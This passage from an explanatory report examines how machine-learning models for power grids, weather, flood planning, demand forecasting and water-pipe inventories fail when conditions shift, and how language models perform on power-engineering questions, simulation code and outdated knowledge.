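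Fault detection failed more seriously. Oelhaf and colleagues measured it by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty stretches a model detects and the share of normal stretches it correctly passes. Random guessing scores 0.5. In familiar conditions, the selected models scored between about 0.83 and 0.95. Under the shift, neural networks scored about 0.99 on some grids, but several random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, fell to about 0.50. These forests reported a fault on nearly every stretch, whether faulty or normal.

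On the double-line grid, a conventional rule that reports a fault whenever the current exceeds a threshold scored 0.916 under the shift, while the selected learned model scored 0.499. Oelhaf and colleagues suggest that the altered conditions may have changed the size of the signals the random forests rely on, but they did not test this explanation. They do not conclude that the conventional rule is better in general.

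For each test, the researchers followed standard practice and chose the model with the best score on validation cases from familiar conditions. This was a random forest in eight of the 12 detection tests, including the ones in which it later failed. An operator who compares products by their ordinary test scores could make the same choice.

### Borrowing data from other grids

A utility with few fault records of its own might use data from other networks. Oelhaf and colleagues tested this by training neural networks on randomly generated grids and applying them to the four test grids, which were not in the training data. Most of the models detected faults with balanced accuracy between about 0.87 and 0.98. Some failed when they had measurements from only one end of the line. For example, models trained at 345 kilovolts scored about 0.50, equivalent to chance, on all the lower-voltage grids.

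The ability to locate faults did not carry over. With measurements from one end of the line, the average error was 27% to 34% of the line's length. Always guessing the average position would give an error of 30% to 31%. One possible reason is that the models received no information about the line's electrical properties, which differ between grids.

Further training on the target grid's own data greatly reduced the location error, to between 8% and 14% on the three higher-voltage grids with measurements from both ends. But models trained only on the target grid's data did about as well. The uncertainty ranges of the two approaches overlapped in 66 of 72 comparisons across all three tasks. Data from other grids can therefore give a utility a usable fault detector before it has its own records, but it is a poor substitute for local records when crews need to locate a fault.

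### Storms stronger than those in the training data

Demand forecasts, outage predictions and flood warnings depend on weather forecasts, so a gap in a weather model's training data can affect an operator whose own records are complete. Conventional weather models calculate the future state of the atmosphere from physical equations. AI weather models learn from records of past weather and use a fraction of the computing power to produce a forecast, but those records contain few examples of the most violent storms.

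In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained an AI weather model on data that excluded the strongest tropical cyclones. The model could not forecast storms of Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. According to Tsao, Chaney and colleagues in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), Sun and colleagues concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker storms. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about many kinds of record-breaking weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026).

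Much of the earlier evidence concerns models that produce a single forecast. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three of these models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For each tropical cyclone, they collected about fifty 15-day forecasts from each model and measured how much probability the forecasts assigned to the places the storm went.

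In 2025, the AI model FGN predicted storm locations more accurately than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and another AI model, GenCast, did so for 78%. In an earlier comparison covering 2021 to 2023, a version of GenCast trained on older data did better for 68% of 106 storms. FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately.

The 41 storms exclude some of the hardest cases. Chalumeau and colleagues started with 53 storms from 2025 and scored a location only if enough forecasts from every model contained a recognisable version of the storm. Across all 53 storms, they report that an average of 79% of FGN's forecasts contained the storm, compared with 66% of ECMWF's, so leaving out storms did not create FGN's advantage.

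FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds in the early and middle parts of the forecast period, while the ECMWF ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. This bias matters to a grid operator because the force of the wind on a pylon rises with roughly the square of its speed, so a wind forecast that is 10% too low understates the force by about 19%.

The training data offer a possible explanation. Both models were first trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones. They were then trained further on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger winds, but the intensity of their storms stayed closer to ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that this resemblance does not prove that the initial training is the cause. If it is, the further training did not eliminate a systematic error learned from ERA5.

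These results do not contradict the experiment by Sun and colleagues, which removed strong cyclones from the training data. Chalumeau and colleagues kept those cyclones in and tested on storms from later years. Their sample also included every storm that reached hurricane strength, so it provides less evidence about the rare storms at the top of the scale. The good results on location show that a model can forecast the path of a new storm well, but not that it can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

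Average scores can hide differences between models. In the 2021–2023 comparison, GenCast and another AI model were almost equally accurate worldwide. GenCast was more accurate near cyclones, but it underestimated peak winds by more. An operator choosing a weather model for storm planning would need to compare how well the models predict the quantity that damages its equipment.

### Rainfall and floods beyond the record

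Engineers size drains and flood defences for events such as the 100-year storm, which a short record may not contain at all. Adding a single event to the record can change the estimate substantially. Tsao and colleagues report that when the American weather agency NOAA updated its Texas figures in 2018 to include Hurricane Harvey, the 24-hour rainfall expected in a 100-year storm around Houston rose by more than three inches (about 76 mm). The new figure is comparable to the earlier estimate for a 500-year storm.

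Tsao and colleagues built StormGen, a generative model that uses the first hours of a storm to produce many possible continuations of its rainfall. They trained it on 268 storms in southeast Texas. To test whether it could extrapolate beyond its training data, they removed the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Harvey, before training. They then gave the model the opening rainfall of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 continuations.

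For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall, and the model did not do systematically worse on more severe storms. These results look more encouraging than those of the cyclone experiment, but the task was easier. Tsao and colleagues had StormGen generate an extreme storm, without specifying its duration or intensity. A forecasting model has to predict that an ordinary beginning will lead to a disaster.

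StormGen's simulations of Hurricane Harvey show both the method's promise and its bias. From a single hour of rainfall, StormGen produced 64 continuations lasting between 32 and 96 hours. The available record of the real storm covers 71 hours. Over two watersheds north of central Houston, the continuations had a median rainfall of 268 mm in the next 24 hours. The reference figure was 168 mm, within their range but well below the middle. StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet. A planner might accept that bias in a stress test, but it would distort an estimate of how often a given flood will occur.

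Tsao and colleagues also compared StormGen with storm transposition, an established method that moves recorded storms to new places within a region. Among the most severe 2% of a set of reference storms, about 45% had a close match in StormGen's collection, 33% in an equally large collection of observed storms and 3% in the transposed collection. The uncertainty ranges for StormGen and the observed storms overlap, which suggests that StormGen's collection did about as well as a real one of the same size. The comparison data come from NOAA's weather model, which uses observations, and not directly from rain gauges.

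The pattern of a storm's rainfall can matter as much as the total. Tsao and colleagues took 39 rainfall patterns from 2015 to 2017, scaled each to the same total of 429 mm in 24 hours, and ran them through a simple flood model of the two Houston watersheds. The middle 80% of the flood peaks ranged from 4,090 to 10,135 cubic metres per second. A standard design storm with the same total, spread evenly over the area, produced a peak of about 4,640, close to the bottom of that range. A defence built for the standard storm could therefore be too small for many of the floods that the region's own rainfall patterns would produce. The exact figures depend on a simplified model and scaled-up storms.

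Generated storms can widen the range of cases that engineers consider, but estimating how likely those cases are is much harder. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, found small changes to the weather of September 2022 that turned Hurricane Fiona towards the east coast of the United States and made it deeper than Hurricane Sandy of 2012. Their search shows that a weather model can produce such a storm, but not how likely it is. Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, estimated how often storms form inside an AI weather model. Their estimates agreed closely with direct counts from the same model, which confirms the calculation but not that the model represents the Atlantic accurately. A model trained on a short record cannot provide independent evidence of how common the events missing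 from that record are.

### Simulated tests and systems in use

Simulation gives researchers the right answer for every case, which operators rarely have, and perfect reference data. Liu and colleagues knew every line rating on their test networks, and they left changes to the network's layout, such as the loss of a line, for later work. Oelhaf and colleagues list missing or delayed measurements and imperfect sensors among the conditions still to test. On a real grid, these problems can occur alongside a shift in demand, so the errors could be larger than in the experiments.

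A shift test also does not measure how often the shift will happen. Suppose an operator used the top-ranked AC method and its network was under heavy load, as in the test, for 1% of the year. With errors of 0.306% in normal hours and 87.063% in heavy-load hours, the average over the year would be about 1.2%, which looks harmless. If heavy load took up 10% of the year, the average would be about 9%. Only the operator's own records can show which figure is closer, and those records may not include the conditions of the coming decade.

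Two of the experiments also leave gaps in testing for false alarms. Chalumeau and colleagues tested only storms that formed, so their scores do not measure how often a model predicts a storm that never forms. Oelhaf and colleagues left harmless switching out of their main fault-detection task, although a protection system that disconnects a healthy line can cause an outage. A model could do well on both tests and still cause an operator serious losses through unnecessary action.

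In other ways, the experiments may exaggerate the danger. Liu and colleagues used standard settings and did not fully tune each method. An operator that knew its limits had changed could also retrain the model. A control-room engineer would probably reject a plan that put twice the permitted load on a line, but an error of 2% or 3% every hot afternoon would be much harder to notice.

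## Experiments on language models in power engineering

In the cyclone experiment, researchers removed the strongest storms from the training data. Researchers who test LLMs can rarely remove part of the training text because it is enormous and most developers do not share it. They can instead ask a question, add a fact the model may lack to the prompt, and ask again. If the answer improves, the model either lacked the fact or was not using it.

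### 200 questions about power systems

For their benchmark PS-HalluBench, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote 200 questions by hand and asked ten LLMs each question once. The models could not search, run code or use a calculation program, and the prompt did not encourage them to doubt a question or decline to answer it. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them. Their grades matched in 97.85% of cases, and they settled the rest by discussion.

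| Category (40 questions each) | What the model has to do | Ten models together | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Calculate a quantity or find the best decision | 31.00% | 60.0% |
| Network layout | Work out which parts of a network connect | 30.00% | 70.0% |
| Operating limits | Find violations of voltage, loading or generator limits | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| False premises | Notice when an assumption in the question is wrong | 55.25% | 87.5% |
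| Abstention | Answer only when the question gives enough information | 58.75% | 87.5% |
| All | | 39.35% | 73.5% |

The average for the ten models depends heavily on which were chosen, since most are small. GPT-5.4 led with 73.5%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 61.0% and Qwen3.5-27B with 55.0%. The test included no Claude or Gemini model and nothing newer than GPT-5.4, such as GPT-6. The 12.5-point gap between the two GPT-5 versions suggests that current models would do better, but not by how much. The questions are also hard by design, so the scores don't measure how often the models would get an engineer's everyday questions wrong.

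### Missing facts and weak calculation

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or because it makes a calculation error, and the overall score does not distinguish between these causes. To find a violated limit, for example, a model may have to calculate the voltage at every point of the network and then compare each voltage with its permitted range.

The causes of error are easier to separate in the layout questions. Ten supplied the network's connections, while the other 30 required the model to recall standard published test networks. GPT-5.4 got nine of the ten right, but only 19 of the 30. When the researchers added verified connection data to the prompt, it got all ten and 29 of the 30, which raised its layout score from 70% to 97.5% without making any correct answer wrong. Most of its layout errors therefore came from missing or misremembered facts.

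A model is likely to know even less about a utility's own confidential network diagrams, so the operator would have to supply them.

Calculation errors need a different remedy. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 had to choose where to connect up to three small generators on a local network to reduce losses and keep voltages close to normal. The networks were invented, so the model could not have remembered anything about them. On its own, it found the best placement in 8 of 40 cases. The researchers then let it propose up to ten placements over five rounds and used a conventional program to calculate the effect of each. With this help, it found the best placement in 28 cases.

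Access to the program does not explain the whole gain, because random proposals checked by the same program succeeded only 23% of the time. A simple rule that ranked locations by load and position on the network did much better and found the best placement in 22 cases. It took a fraction of a second, while the model typically needed more than seven minutes. However, the rule's mistakes were larger, and its plans across all cases were on average 21.8% worse than the best available, compared with 2.9% for the model.

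### Declining to answer

Of the 40 abstention questions, 19 can be answered and 21 lack essential information. One of the 21 is about which way power flows along a line, but it gives only the size of the voltage at each end, and the direction depends on the relative timing of the two voltages. Together, the ten models were right on 41.43% of the unanswerable questions and 77.89% of the answerable ones. Both figures are uncertain because there are so few questions, but their ranges (30–53% and 70–86%) do not overlap.

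Good models did much better than these averages. GPT-5.4 made only five mistakes in the whole category, so it handled at least 16 of the 21 unanswerable questions correctly. The weakest models got about a third of the 40 questions right.

Models also differ in how often they decline questions about events after their training. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated when each model's knowledge of events ends and compared refusal rates for questions about events before and after that date. GPT-OSS-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, refused 5.9% of the earlier questions and 32.2% of the later ones. It attempted about two-thirds of the later questions, even though it had probably never read about the events. Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused considerably more often. A model can also decline too often. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall of world events, Sabiá-3 had unusually high refusal rates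 even for events before its stated cutoff.

An operator can use fixed rules instead of an LLM to check whether a request contains enough information. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses requests to connect new power stations or large customers to a grid. The agent first uses fixed rules to check for the necessary details, such as the location, capacity and type of equipment, and prompts the user for anything missing. The LLM then chooses which simulations to run. In 50 test scenarios with DeepSeek-V3, the agent extracted the details correctly every time and chose the right tool in 84.0% of cases. In a separate set of tests, it passed 49 of 56.

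Those scores cover the whole agent, so they do not show how many wrong answers the check prevented. Such a check also catches only omissions that someone thought to list. A request that includes every detail but has the wrong capacity would pass.

### Writing programs for grid simulations

An LLM can avoid doing arithmetic by writing a program that calls simulation software, but it then has to know the software. Wu, Wang and Fan tested this knowledge in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (2026). They used PowerCodeBench, a set of 2,000 requests in ordinary language for pandapower, a software library that simulates electricity grids. A typical request is to disconnect a line, change a transformer and report the lowest voltage on the network. They ran each generated program and compared its result with that of a verified program,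 allowing a difference of about 1%.

One experiment tested ten open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers to keep network data private. On the first attempt and without help, these models got an average of 5.8% of the tasks right, and the best got 15%. Four commercial models scored between 4% and 24%.

To find out what the models lacked, Wu and colleagues wrote short test questions about all 275 documented functions and classes in the library. Some asked a model to pick the real name of a function from four options or to say what the function does. Others asked it to recall how to call the function or to write a working example. Eight of the nine larger open-weight models scored above 0.90 on what functions do, but none reached 0.50 on working examples, and the best score for recognising names was 0.536, where guessing would give 0.25. The models mostly lacked the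 exact names and syntax, rather than knowledge of what the functions do.

Two power engineers then classified 100 failed programs. Nearly half (47 or 48, depending on the engineer) used a function, attribute or module path that does not exist, and another 11 to 13 misused a real one. In 28, the model planned the analysis wrongly, for instance by using the wrong network. The researchers balanced the sample across model sizes and included programs written with help, so these counts do not represent the proportions an operator would see in practice.

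The models did best on routine power-flow studies. Most unassisted models scored close to zero on specialised work, such as calculating fault currents or estimating the state of the grid from measurements, and did badly on the short questions about the functions involved. This fits the earlier finding that LLMs are worse at rarely mentioned facts. But specialised studies are also harder in other ways, so rarity may not fully explain the low scores.

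### What an error message leaves out

When a model's program calls a function that does not exist, the computer reports the error and the model can try again. But the error message does not supply the correct name, so a model that never learned it can only make another plausible guess.

After up to three retries with error messages, average accuracy rose from 5.8% to 11.7%. The smallest model stayed at zero, while models with 70 billion parameters or more gained between 3 and 15 percentage points. Many of the repaired programs ran but returned the wrong quantity, and the models got no further help with these because a program that runs to the end produces no error message.

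On a subset of 200 tasks, a high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini's unassisted score from 25% to 40.5%. Adding documentation and repairs raised the score to 68%, so reasoning alone did not make up for everything the model didn't know about the library.

### Choosing which documentation to supply

The library's documentation contains the missing names, but it is too long to include with every request. Wu and colleagues compared several ways to select the relevant parts.

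| Help given before the first attempt | Average accuracy of ten open-weight models |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| Function names only | 9.0% |
| Keyword search of the documentation | 11.0% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 12.1% |
| Selected documentation | 36.7% |
| Everything about the functions the task seems to need | 38.1% |

The selective method predicts which functions a request needs, then uses the model's scores on the short questions to help choose which details about them to supply. Most of its advantage seems to come from predicting the functions. In a check on three models, treating every function as equally unfamiliar changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Supplying everything about the predicted functions worked slightly better on average but made the prompts about 2.4 times as long. Supplying names without explanations could lower scores, and the largest Llama model's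 fell from 13.5% to 4.2%.

The ranking did not hold for other software. On OpenDSS, a simulator for local distribution networks, three models scored 63% to 76% with ordinary search by meaning and 16% to 38% with the selective method. On PyPSA, a third library, one model did clearly better with search, and the results for the other two were inconclusive. These pilots had only 90 tasks per library, but they are a reason not to judge retrieval in general by its scores of 11% to 12% on pandapower.

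One OpenDSS result suggests that short questions can overestimate how well a model will use its knowledge in a complete program. Qwen2.5-32B correctly reproduced 72 of 76 command names when asked about them one at a time, so the selective method gave it little help with names. But when it wrote complete programs for control devices, 17 of 18 failed because they used names that do not exist, such as "Tap" instead of "TapNumber". When the prompt always included the names, all 18 programs ran.

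### Right number, wrong analysis

A program can also produce the right number without performing the requested analysis. If disconnecting a line barely affects the lowest voltage, a program that leaves it connected will still pass the test. Wu and colleagues had engineers review a sample of accepted programs that the open-weight models had written with selected documentation and repairs. They estimate that 81.5% of such programs performed the requested analysis. The rest had faults such as using the wrong network, leaving out a change or reading the result from the wrong table.

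Documentation made it less common for a program to produce the right number without following the request. In 170 cases, the same model got the right number both with documentation and with error messages alone. Of the programs written with documentation, 87.6% followed the request, compared with 65.9% of those written with error messages alone. An operator who checked only the numbers would have accepted all of them.

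### Further training on examples from one grid

Operators can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own examples. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, did this for safety shutoffs, in which a utility disconnects lines to avoid starting wildfires. The model has to suggest a few more lines to open so that fewer customers lose power. With suggestions from untuned GPT-4.1-mini, the power-flow calculation found no workable state of the grid in half of the scenarios. Fine-tuning on 200 scenarios from a simulated 118-bus network reduced such failures to single digits. A small conventional neural network trained on the same examples failed least often.

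The model's input left out the network's numerical data, so it had to learn from the examples which lines were worth opening. That is a drawback if the network changes, because a fine-tuned model then needs new examples and another round of training, whereas an operator can replace a diagram in a prompt within minutes.

These experiments all concern electricity. Operators in water, transport and telecommunications use other software and follow other rules, which the models' training data may cover much more or much less, so the scores do not apply to those sectors. The experiments also deal mainly with missing knowledge. The evidence on outdated knowledge comes largely from law, software and public administration.

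### Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

Developers usually state a single knowledge cutoff for a model, but its effective cutoff varies by subject. Suppose the training text runs to the end of July and a technical standard changed in May. Decades of manuals, course notes and forum answers cite the old edition, and less than three months of text cites the new one. The model may well repeat the old requirement, which would put its effective cutoff for that standard before May, even if it gives the correct result of an election held in June.

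*Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) proposed a way to measure a model's effective cutoff. According to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), the method measures how well a model predicts versions of the same texts from different months and takes the best-predicted month as the cutoff. The 2026 paper tested two small OLMo 2 models on 18 facts whose answers change over time, and the models' answers did not clearly indicate a single year.

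A model's reliable knowledge can end well before its stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* gives a stated cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's reliable knowledge of events ended around September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, the model output September 2021, so an engineer who checks this way would get a date further off than the developer's. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

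A model may know only part of a single event. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and merged about 10,000 local units, here called wards, into 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the new map. Four of the models that knew about the reform could name the new province for 68% to 84% of the old wards whose province had merged into one with a different name, but they could name the new ward for at most 4% of renamed wards. A utility that used one of these models to update its customers' addresses would get almost every renamed ward wrong, even where the province was right.

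### Old answers from models that know the new ones

A model may also have learned about a change and still give the old answer. Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the right new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. Only 20 of the 67 models met this threshold, and Gemini 4 Argon, one of the newest tested, was not among them.

They then asked the 20 models the same questions without mentioning the reform. Fourteen of them, including GPT-6, gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 52%. When the question included a month and year after the reform, most of the models went back to using the new provinces, and six answered every question correctly. Questions that don't mention the reform would therefore make most of these models look ignorant of it, while questions that do would overstate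 how reliable they are in ordinary use.

The position of the date affected the models' answers. Many chat systems put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. With the date there and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. With the date in the question and reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Phan and Nguyen ran these comparisons after seeing their first results. They used 80 questions and mostly ran them once each, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

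Adding a date to the question made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly place some wards in a neighbouring province when those wards had stayed in the same one. The wording of the test may also exaggerate the problem, because naming an abolished district encourages models to give the old province. When the researchers used the new ward names instead, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave the new province first, but DeepSeek's model still gave the old one for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. The study covers one reform in one language and has no matching questions in English, so it cannot show whether models are more out of date about Vietnam than about other countries.

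### Outdated documents in the archive

Retrieval can give a model information it has not learned, but the retrieved document may contain a rule that has since been withdrawn. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested what happens when a search returns an outdated document to a model that had answered correctly without it. In questions on law, software and policy, between 17% and 91% of correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and the subject. When the researchers supplied up-to-date documents for 87 medical questions, no correct answer became wrong and every model answered at least 86 correctly, which indicates that retrieval itself did not cause the errors.

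Archives often contain both old and new versions of a document. When Phan and Nguyen supplied old and new passages together, seven small models with no knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions, compared with 2% to 19% when given only the new passage. Five models with knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers to at most 5%, though they were also larger or came from other developers. Labelling each passage with its date helped the small models by at most four percentage points. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of automated checking, reports in its review of related work that larger models benefit from an explicit statement of when the old evidence stops applying. An operator using a small model would probably gain more from excluding withdrawn documents from the search.

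Removing superseded rules from an archive can also cause errors, because an engineer may need the rule that was in force when a substation was built. The same review cites work in which a search of an archive with only current laws returned the wrong version of a provision. An operator also cannot safely rely on an LLM to work out the current text from a list of amendments. In another study cited in the review, the models produced exactly the right text in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of amendments.

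The gains on PowerCodeBench do not reflect this risk, because the documentation always matched the installed version of the software. An operator could test for it by adapting a method from *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions in German. The study looked for provisions that had changed in substance after a model's cutoff, such as a new deadline or threshold, and used questions that only the new version answers correctly.

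A test can be out of date. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) presents a large set of LLM-generated engineering questions and answers, and warns that the items on design and technical codes may refer to superseded material. It advises organisations to check those items before training a model on them. An operator that skipped the check could train a new model on old rules and then score its outdated answers as correct.

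## Observation of systems in use: demand forecasts and buried pipes

The operator of a real network can check a demand forecast within a day, but may not be able to check a prediction about a buried pipe for decades. Two well-recorded cases show how much this matters. In France, the first COVID-19 lockdown in 2020 made years of electricity records outdated within days. In Flint, Michigan, the city had to find its lead water pipes even though its records were often missing or wrong.

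### How forecasters train and score a demand model

EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts demand chiefly with generalised additive models. Such a model adds up a separate effect for each input:

forecast = constant + effect of weekday + effect of yesterday's demand + effect of temperature + …

Training estimates the size and shape of each effect from past data. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a model of this kind, which three EDF researchers built from the public demand figures of RTE, the French grid operator. They trained a separate version for each of the 48 half-hours of the day, on data from January 2012 to August 2019. The inputs include the weekday, the time of year, several measures of temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier.

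To score the model, they divided the size of each error by the actual demand and averaged the results. A forecast of 51,000 MW when actual demand is 50,000 MW has an error of 2%. This score does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so forecasters also need the average signed error to detect a consistent bias.

From September 2019 to mid-March 2020, the model's average error was 1.39%. The researchers gave it the actual temperatures. A real day-ahead forecast has to use predicted temperatures, so it would probably have been somewhat less accurate.

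### French demand in the 2020 lockdown

When the French lockdown began on 17 March 2020, non-essential businesses closed, electricity demand dropped, and every day's consumption pattern came to resemble a Saturday's. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimated the drop at 5.6 gigawatts (GW) in France and 3.3 GW in Germany. The French model's average error rose to 4.83% in the first month.

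The errors also became one-sided. At the start of the lockdown, all the models that Obst and colleagues plotted tended to forecast too much demand, and the unadapted one kept doing so. Its inputs were up to date and included the previous day's low demand, but the relation it had learned between those inputs and the next day's demand was outdated. Demand normally jumps on Mondays because businesses reopen, and the model kept adding much of that jump. When the researchers let the model adjust to lockdown data, the weight it gave to the previous day's demand fell most for Mondays and rose most for Saturdays.

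The problem persisted as people settled into the lockdown. From 16 April to 7 June, the unadapted model's average error was 3.12%, more than twice its earlier level.

### What adaptation recovered

Obst and colleagues compared several ways of updating the model. The table gives the average error of each.

| Method | Before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
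| Kalman filter, no break | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, break at lockdown | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Further training on French lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Adjustment learned from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

A Kalman filter compares each forecast with the demand that followed and adjusts the weight of each effect. The version in the table assumes that the right weights never change, so a few days of lockdown data have little effect on them after almost eight years of earlier data. This version barely improved the forecast. The researchers then reset the filter's uncertainty on the first day of lockdown, which made it respond much more strongly to new data, and the error fell to 2.79%. Most of the improvement therefore came from someone recognising that the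 old records no longer applied.

Italy had locked down a week before France. Over the first two days, the Italian adjustment reduced the typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the Italian adjustment did worse than no adaptation. Another country's data can fill a gap for a few days, but the operator has to replace them as soon as it has its own.

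The most accurate forecast in the first month was a mix that gave more weight to whichever forecasts had recently improved it. Treating every day as a Saturday gave a poor forecast by itself, but adding it to the mix reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because it was usually too low while the others were too high. The mix removed about two-thirds of the extra error in the first month and nearly all of it in the following weeks. These shares are approximate because the comparison period covers autumn and winter, while the lockdown fell in spring.

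Obst and colleagues report that experts also had to manually correct the poor forecasts of the first few weeks, but they give no score for those corrections. They also cite a researcher whose method treated the lockdown as a run of non-working days and forecast French demand much better than the grid operator had.

Another remedy was to add information that the models had never used. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that some day-ahead forecast errors almost tripled in lockdown. It proposed further training on new observations, plus a correction based on mobility data, which measure how much people move. The correction needed very few days of lockdown data because it estimated only a simple linear relation.

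Researchers developed and tested all these methods on a lockdown that had already happened. Although the models in the 2024 study had the dates of the lockdowns, one family of methods still had trouble capturing the sudden changes.

The lockdown also left a gap in later training data. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) explains that forecasting stayed difficult for months afterwards because nobody knew which new habits, such as working from home, would last, and because the spring of 2020 had disrupted the yearly pattern that models learn from.

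### Data centres and other loads without a history

Large data centres present forecasters with a problem similar to that of the lockdown. The French models had plenty of records that suddenly stopped applying, whereas a new data centre has hardly any. *HyperLoad* (2025) forecasts the electricity that data centres need for cooling, and every model it tested did worse when data were scarce. The paper's own model, which builds on an LLM, lost less accuracy than the others.

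More records do not help much if the computing work changes. *Regime-Adaptive Weighted Ensemble Learning for Computing-Driven Dynamic Load Forecasting* (2026) reports that AI data centres move between several modes of operation, and a forecast that combines models in fixed proportions may miss a sudden ramp in demand. *Deployment-Efficient Short-Term Load Forecasting in AI Data Centers via Sequence-to-Point Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that a single computing node is substantially harder to forecast than a whole cluster, because each change of job can shift the node's consumption abruptly.

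A cluster's consumption can also shift. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses measurements from a cluster of 448 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. One model gave a range for demand 24 hours ahead that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time. After use of the cluster rose in mid-May, the range contained only 63.4% of outcomes. A grid operator who used that range to decide how much reserve capacity to keep would have kept too little, or kept it at the wrong times.

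The researchers then continuously adjusted the range based on recent errors, and coverage recovered to 87.3%. A different type of model, a neural network, stayed close to 90% without correction. These results come from one cluster, far smaller than the sites that worry grid operators, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

Some changes in demand happen too quickly for forecasters to correct for them. In July 2026, nearly 4,000 MW of data-centre load in northern Virginia disconnected unexpectedly, according to *Loadability Assessment for Large-Load Integration* (2026). That is ten times the gap between forecast and actual demand at which ISO New England's forecasters rerun their models, and a forecast based on weather, weekday and past demand would not have predicted it.

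### Why Flint could not find its lead pipes

A service line is the pipe that connects a building to the water main. Many older American lines are made of lead, which is especially harmful to children. In April 2014, Flint switched its water supply to the Flint River without the treatment needed to prevent corrosion, and lead from the pipes got into the drinking water. The city began replacing its hazardous lines in 2016 but did not know where they were.

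Federal rules had required the city to keep an inventory, but it had failed to do so. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) reports that officials eventually found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the basement of the water department, along with a set of annotated maps. Some entries were blank and others read "Copper/?". Many listed two materials without saying which part of the line was made of which. The city owns the part under the street and the property owner owns the part under the yard, and the two parts are often made of different materials.

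Crews later exposed thousands of lines, which made it possible to check the records. In the table, "hazardous" means at least one part of the line was lead or galvanised steel, which can hold lead.

| City record | Lines checked | Copper throughout | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 75% | 25% |
| Copper and lead | 1,076 | 10% | 88% |
| Galvanised or other | 2,094 | 5% | 93% |
| Lead | 84 | 29% | 68% |
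| Unknown | 2,034 | 7% | 90% |

A quarter of the lines recorded as copper were hazardous, as were nine in ten of those with no recorded material. Officials had picked many of the homes because they expected to find lead, so these are not citywide rates. But they do show that a utility can't assume a missing record is unrelated to the hazard.

### Estimating the chance that a line is hazardous

Abernethy and colleagues, who worked with the city, built a model that gives each home a probability. Its inputs include the home's age, value and location, the old records and the results of water tests. The model first combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. It then adjusts the probabilities by precinct. Where crews have checked few homes, it pulls the precinct's estimate towards the city average, so that two or three digs do not decide the result for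 the whole precinct.

Age, value and location were the most informative inputs. The old records were unreliable but still useful, because the model could learn how often each kind of entry was wrong.

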